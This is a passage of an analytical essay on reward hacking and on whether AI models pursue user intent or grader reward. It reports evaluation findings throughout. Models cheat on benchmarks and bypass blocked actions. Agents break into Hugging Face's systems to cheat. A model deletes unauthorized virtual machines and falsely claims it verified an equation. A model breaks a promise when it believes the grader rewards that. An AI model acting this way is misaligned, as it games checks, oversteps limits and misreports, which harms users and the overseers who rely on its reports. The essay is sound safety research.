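With the gold rings, the goal of keeping objects came from the system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer or business supplies before the conversation begins. The model was therefore not acting against everyone's intent, and a model that ranked the business above the user would have some reason to be stingy. Choi and colleagues show that a model can recognize what a user means and set it aside for a competing goal, but they supplied that goal themselves. In METR's evaluations, nobody had told the models to value the score above the task.

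### Rates in 2026

Reward hacking persisted in 2026. According to Rogero, METR found that Claude Opus 4.6 tried to reward hack about 80% of the time on tasks in an early version of the MirrorCode benchmark. METR later recorded more cheating from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than from any other public model it had evaluated with the same agent software. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to cheat on an evaluation. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) concluded in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that the agents realized this was out of scope and unethical but joined in anyway.

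OpenAI measures how often its models go beyond what the user intended in ordinary work. It takes past coding tasks from its own staff, has a new model redo the final turn with simulated tools, and uses an AI monitor to rate any misbehaviour by severity. Level 3 covers actions that a reasonable user would probably not anticipate and would strongly object to. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol reached this level more often than GPT-5.5, though still rarely. OpenAI attributes such behaviour to overeagerness to finish the task and to treating anything not clearly prohibited as allowed. It suspects that Sol's greater persistence made this worse.

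OpenAI's examples differ in how clearly they show a model acting against the user's intent. In one, a user authorized Sol to delete three virtual machines (simulated computers). Sol could not find them and deleted work on three others instead, without asking. That could be a terrible guess about what the user would accept. In another, Sol wrote in a research draft that it had computed and verified an equation, although it knew it had not. It is hard to see how any reading of the request would make that false claim helpful.

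The next flagship model did much better. The table compares the two models on measures from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). The first three rows show results at the highest reasoning effort.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Retried or bypassed an action that an automatic reviewer had blocked | 5% | 0% |
| Worked around a warning or an access restriction | 64% | 19% |
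| Attacked a system outside its task when the task was extremely hard or impossible | 55.4% | 0% |
| Caused an unintended outcome in simulated office work | 18.8% | 3.4% |
| The same, with written rules on when to ask the user | 8.0% | 3.0% |
| Received a flag at severity 3 or above in replayed coding tasks | 0.135% | 0.063% |

OpenAI designed the tests in the first five rows to provoke failures, so their rates are much higher than those in the last row. The last row represents 73 flags for Sol and 34 for Astra in 54,218 tasks. Milder problems, such as overstating confidence, were flagged far more often, in 19.5% of tasks for Sol and 13.6% for Astra.

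Astra's restraint depended partly on explicit limits. The UK's AI Security Institute tested it in simulated security exercises where earlier attempts had failed. Astra attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention internet access, but in only 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. In the runs that the institute examined most closely, Astra always considered in its reasoning what was in scope. It also often asked for permission, but sometimes went ahead after receiving only automated replies.

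OpenAI penalized cheating and unauthorized actions in other training tasks, so Astra might have learned to respect what users want, or it might have learned that graders punish cheating. Remarks about possibly being in an evaluation appeared in 9.6% of the replayed tasks for Astra and 2.8% for Sol. Astra still received about 57% fewer level-3 flags than Sol when tasks with such a remark from either model were left out. But Apollo Research, which tested Astra separately, found such remarks in 41% of samples at one setting. It did not regard Astra's low rates of misbehaviour as substantial evidence about the model's alignment.

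Progress may not have been steady since then, though the evidence here is one commentator's impression rather than a measured rate. In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, Mowshowitz (2026) judged that the next version, GPT-6.2 Astra, was very good at pursuing what an AI grader would favour, which might not match the user's intent, and had difficulty working out what the user wanted.

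### Promises and what the grader rewards

Evidence that a model acted against the user's intent doesn't show what goal it was pursuing. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* gave copies of o3 opposite beliefs about what the grader and people prefer. In one coding task, the model had explicitly promised a supervisor to be honest and could complete the task only by breaking that promise. One copy had learned that the grader rewards finishing the task and that OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. The other had learned the reverse.

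The copy of a late version of o3 that thought the grader rewarded completion broke its promise 87% of the time. The copy that thought the grader rewarded honesty did so 9% of the time. For an earlier version, the figures were 40% and 24%. Expressed as ratios of odds, these are

$$\frac{0.87/0.13}{0.09/0.91} \approx 68 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{0.40/0.60}{0.24/0.76} \approx 2.1$$

Swapping the two preferences multiplied the odds of a broken promise by about 68 late in training and by about 2 earlier. The late version followed the grader's preference in both setups, including the one where the leadership supposedly wanted the task finished. It often stated this choice in its chain of thought. This fits Cotra's prediction that training can teach a capable model to pursue what scores well when that differs from what people intended.

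These versions of o3 lacked safety training, so they aren't a fair sample of released models. But *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* also covers gpt-oss-120b, which OpenAI has released for anyone to download. That model's behaviour shifted towards the grader's supposed preference by 33 percentage points on average. After further training taught it to cheat on tests, the shift was 86 points, so learning one kind of cheating had made the model much more responsive to the grader in general.

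### Giving permission in training

According to Rogero's summary of 2025 research by Anthropic, models that learned reward hacking during training became much more likely to deceive people, disrupt monitoring and sabotage safety research. Later training on human feedback removed this behaviour from casual chats but not from more complex tasks.

Inoculation prompting, which gives the model permission to hack during training, worked better. The model may still hack and earn reward for it, but this leads to much less bad behaviour of other kinds.

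When two training runs let a model exploit the same faulty tests for the same rewards, but the instructions permit this in only one run, the resulting models behave differently. If training just strengthened whichever acts earned reward, they should turn out alike. The difference suggests that a model learns from how an act relates to the instructions. A model that exploits the tests without permission is also disregarding what people asked for, and if it learns to do this, it has reason to deceive them elsewhere, whereas a model with permission is doing what they said. If so, models recognize whether they are going against someone's wishes, and training could strengthen a disposition to respect those wishes as well as one to ignore them.

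But the result has other possible explanations, and Rogero notes that researchers understand poorly why the method works. One is that permission simply leaves less for training to change. Suppose a model would hack 5% of the time without permission and 90% of the time with it, and training raises both rates to 99%. Measured in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds, the changes are

$$\ln\frac{0.99}{0.01} - \ln\frac{0.05}{0.95} \approx 7.5 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \ln\frac{0.99}{0.01} - \ln\frac{0.90}{0.10} \approx 2.4$$

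These rates are invented to illustrate how permission could cut the required change to about a third. A smaller change might have fewer side effects even if the model had no concept of obedience.

Associations from pretraining could also produce the effect. In human writing, people who cheat often lie and sabotage too, so rewarding a model for forbidden cheating may push it towards imitating that sort of character. People who use a trick with permission are not like that. If this explanation is right, the model responds to what the act implies about a character, whether or not it has any goal of following intent.

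The bad behaviour may instead remain but appear only in certain contexts. In *Conditional Misalignment*, which Rogero cites when discussing the method's gaps, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) argue that common remedies can hide misalignment that still appears when the context contains certain triggers. A model trained with permission to hack might behave well in ordinary conversation but badly when a request resembles its training.

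A different prompt could help to separate these explanations. Developers could tell the model that they don't want it to cheat but that systems in its position usually do. This might make hacking as likely as permission does. In that case, training would again have little to change, and if that is what limits the spread of bad behaviour, the behaviour should spread less here too. If the act's relation to the instruction is what matters, the bad behaviour should spread anyway, because the model would be earning reward for something its developers had said they did not want. The account based on character makes the same prediction, so this experiment would not separate it from learning about the instruction.

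### Three readings of the evidence

A model that hacks may never have learned the goal of following intent. It may have that goal alongside a drive to score well. Or it may have the goal and misjudge what the user wants. A simple formula for how attractive a shortcut is, compared with stopping and reporting the problem, shows how these differ:

$$V = w_S\,g + w_I\big[(1-p)\,b - p\,c\big]$$

Here *w_S* is the weight the model gives to scoring, and *g* is the extra score it expects from the shortcut. *w_I* is the weight it gives to the user's intent, and *p* is its estimate of the probability that the user would not want the shortcut. The user gains *b* if they are happy with the shortcut and loses *c* if they are not. The model takes the shortcut when *V* is above zero. If it never learned to follow intent, *w_I* is zero. If it only misjudges the task, *w_S* is zero and it takes the shortcut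 because *p* is too low. If it has both goals, both weights are positive.

Misjudgment explains much of the milder overreach. It fits the tax experiment, the deleted virtual machines and OpenAI's account of permissive reading. It would also explain why Sol's unintended outcomes fell from 18.8% to 8.0% when it had rules about asking, and why Astra showed more restraint once its instructions ruled out the internet. Rogero quotes another study, by Kunvar Thaman, in which 72% of hacking episodes included an explicit rationale, often presenting the exploit as legitimate problem-solving. On an artificial puzzle, a model might honestly think that any clever solution counts.

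Misjudgment doesn't explain the cases METR described well, though. If *b* and *c* are equal, a model that only misjudges should take the shortcut only when it thinks the user is more likely than not to accept it, but METR concluded that the models knew users did not intend the cheating. Misjudgment also doesn't explain why the late version of o3 kept or broke the same promise depending on what it thought the grader rewarded.

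That result is the best evidence that a model can lack the goal altogether, or give it very little weight. But GPT-5 mostly stopped cheating on the conflicting SWE-bench tasks once it could flag them for a human, even though flagging ended the run with the tests still failing. A model whose only goal was to pass the tests would have kept cheating. However, GPT-5 might have expected an unseen grader to prefer honesty. The late version of o3 kept its promise 91% of the time when it thought honesty earned the reward, so good behaviour alone can't show whether a model has the goal.

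A mixture of goals fits the widest range of results. Let *b* and *c* both be 1. If a model is already 90% sure the shortcut is unwanted, the weight against the shortcut is 0.8*w_I*, and an explicit prohibition raises it only to *w_I*. The prohibition therefore changes the model's behaviour only if its drive to score is between these two values, which would explain why METR's added instructions did so little. If a model starts out 50% sure, the weight against the shortcut is zero, so any drive to score is enough for it to take the shortcut, and a prohibition can make a very large difference. GPT-5's fall from 92% to 1% on the shorter tasks may be an example. The 33-point shift in gpt-oss-120b also looks more like partial deference to the grader than like complete deference or none.

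The weights could also vary with the setting, as the forecasters of Agent-3's goals expected. Anthropic's models behaved well in casual chats and badly on complex tasks after the same training on human feedback. But a mixture with adjustable weights can fit almost any pattern, so its good fit is weaker evidence than it seems. For models released in 2025 and 2026, the mixture is still the most plausible of the three explanations, with misjudgment responsible for many of the less serious cases.

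Better evidence would come from giving a released model the same treatment as o3, so that it believes the grader rewards a shortcut that the user does not want. The beliefs would have to come from training, because when researchers stated such preferences in the prompt, GPT-5.5 recognized the test and submitted the code that the user preferred.
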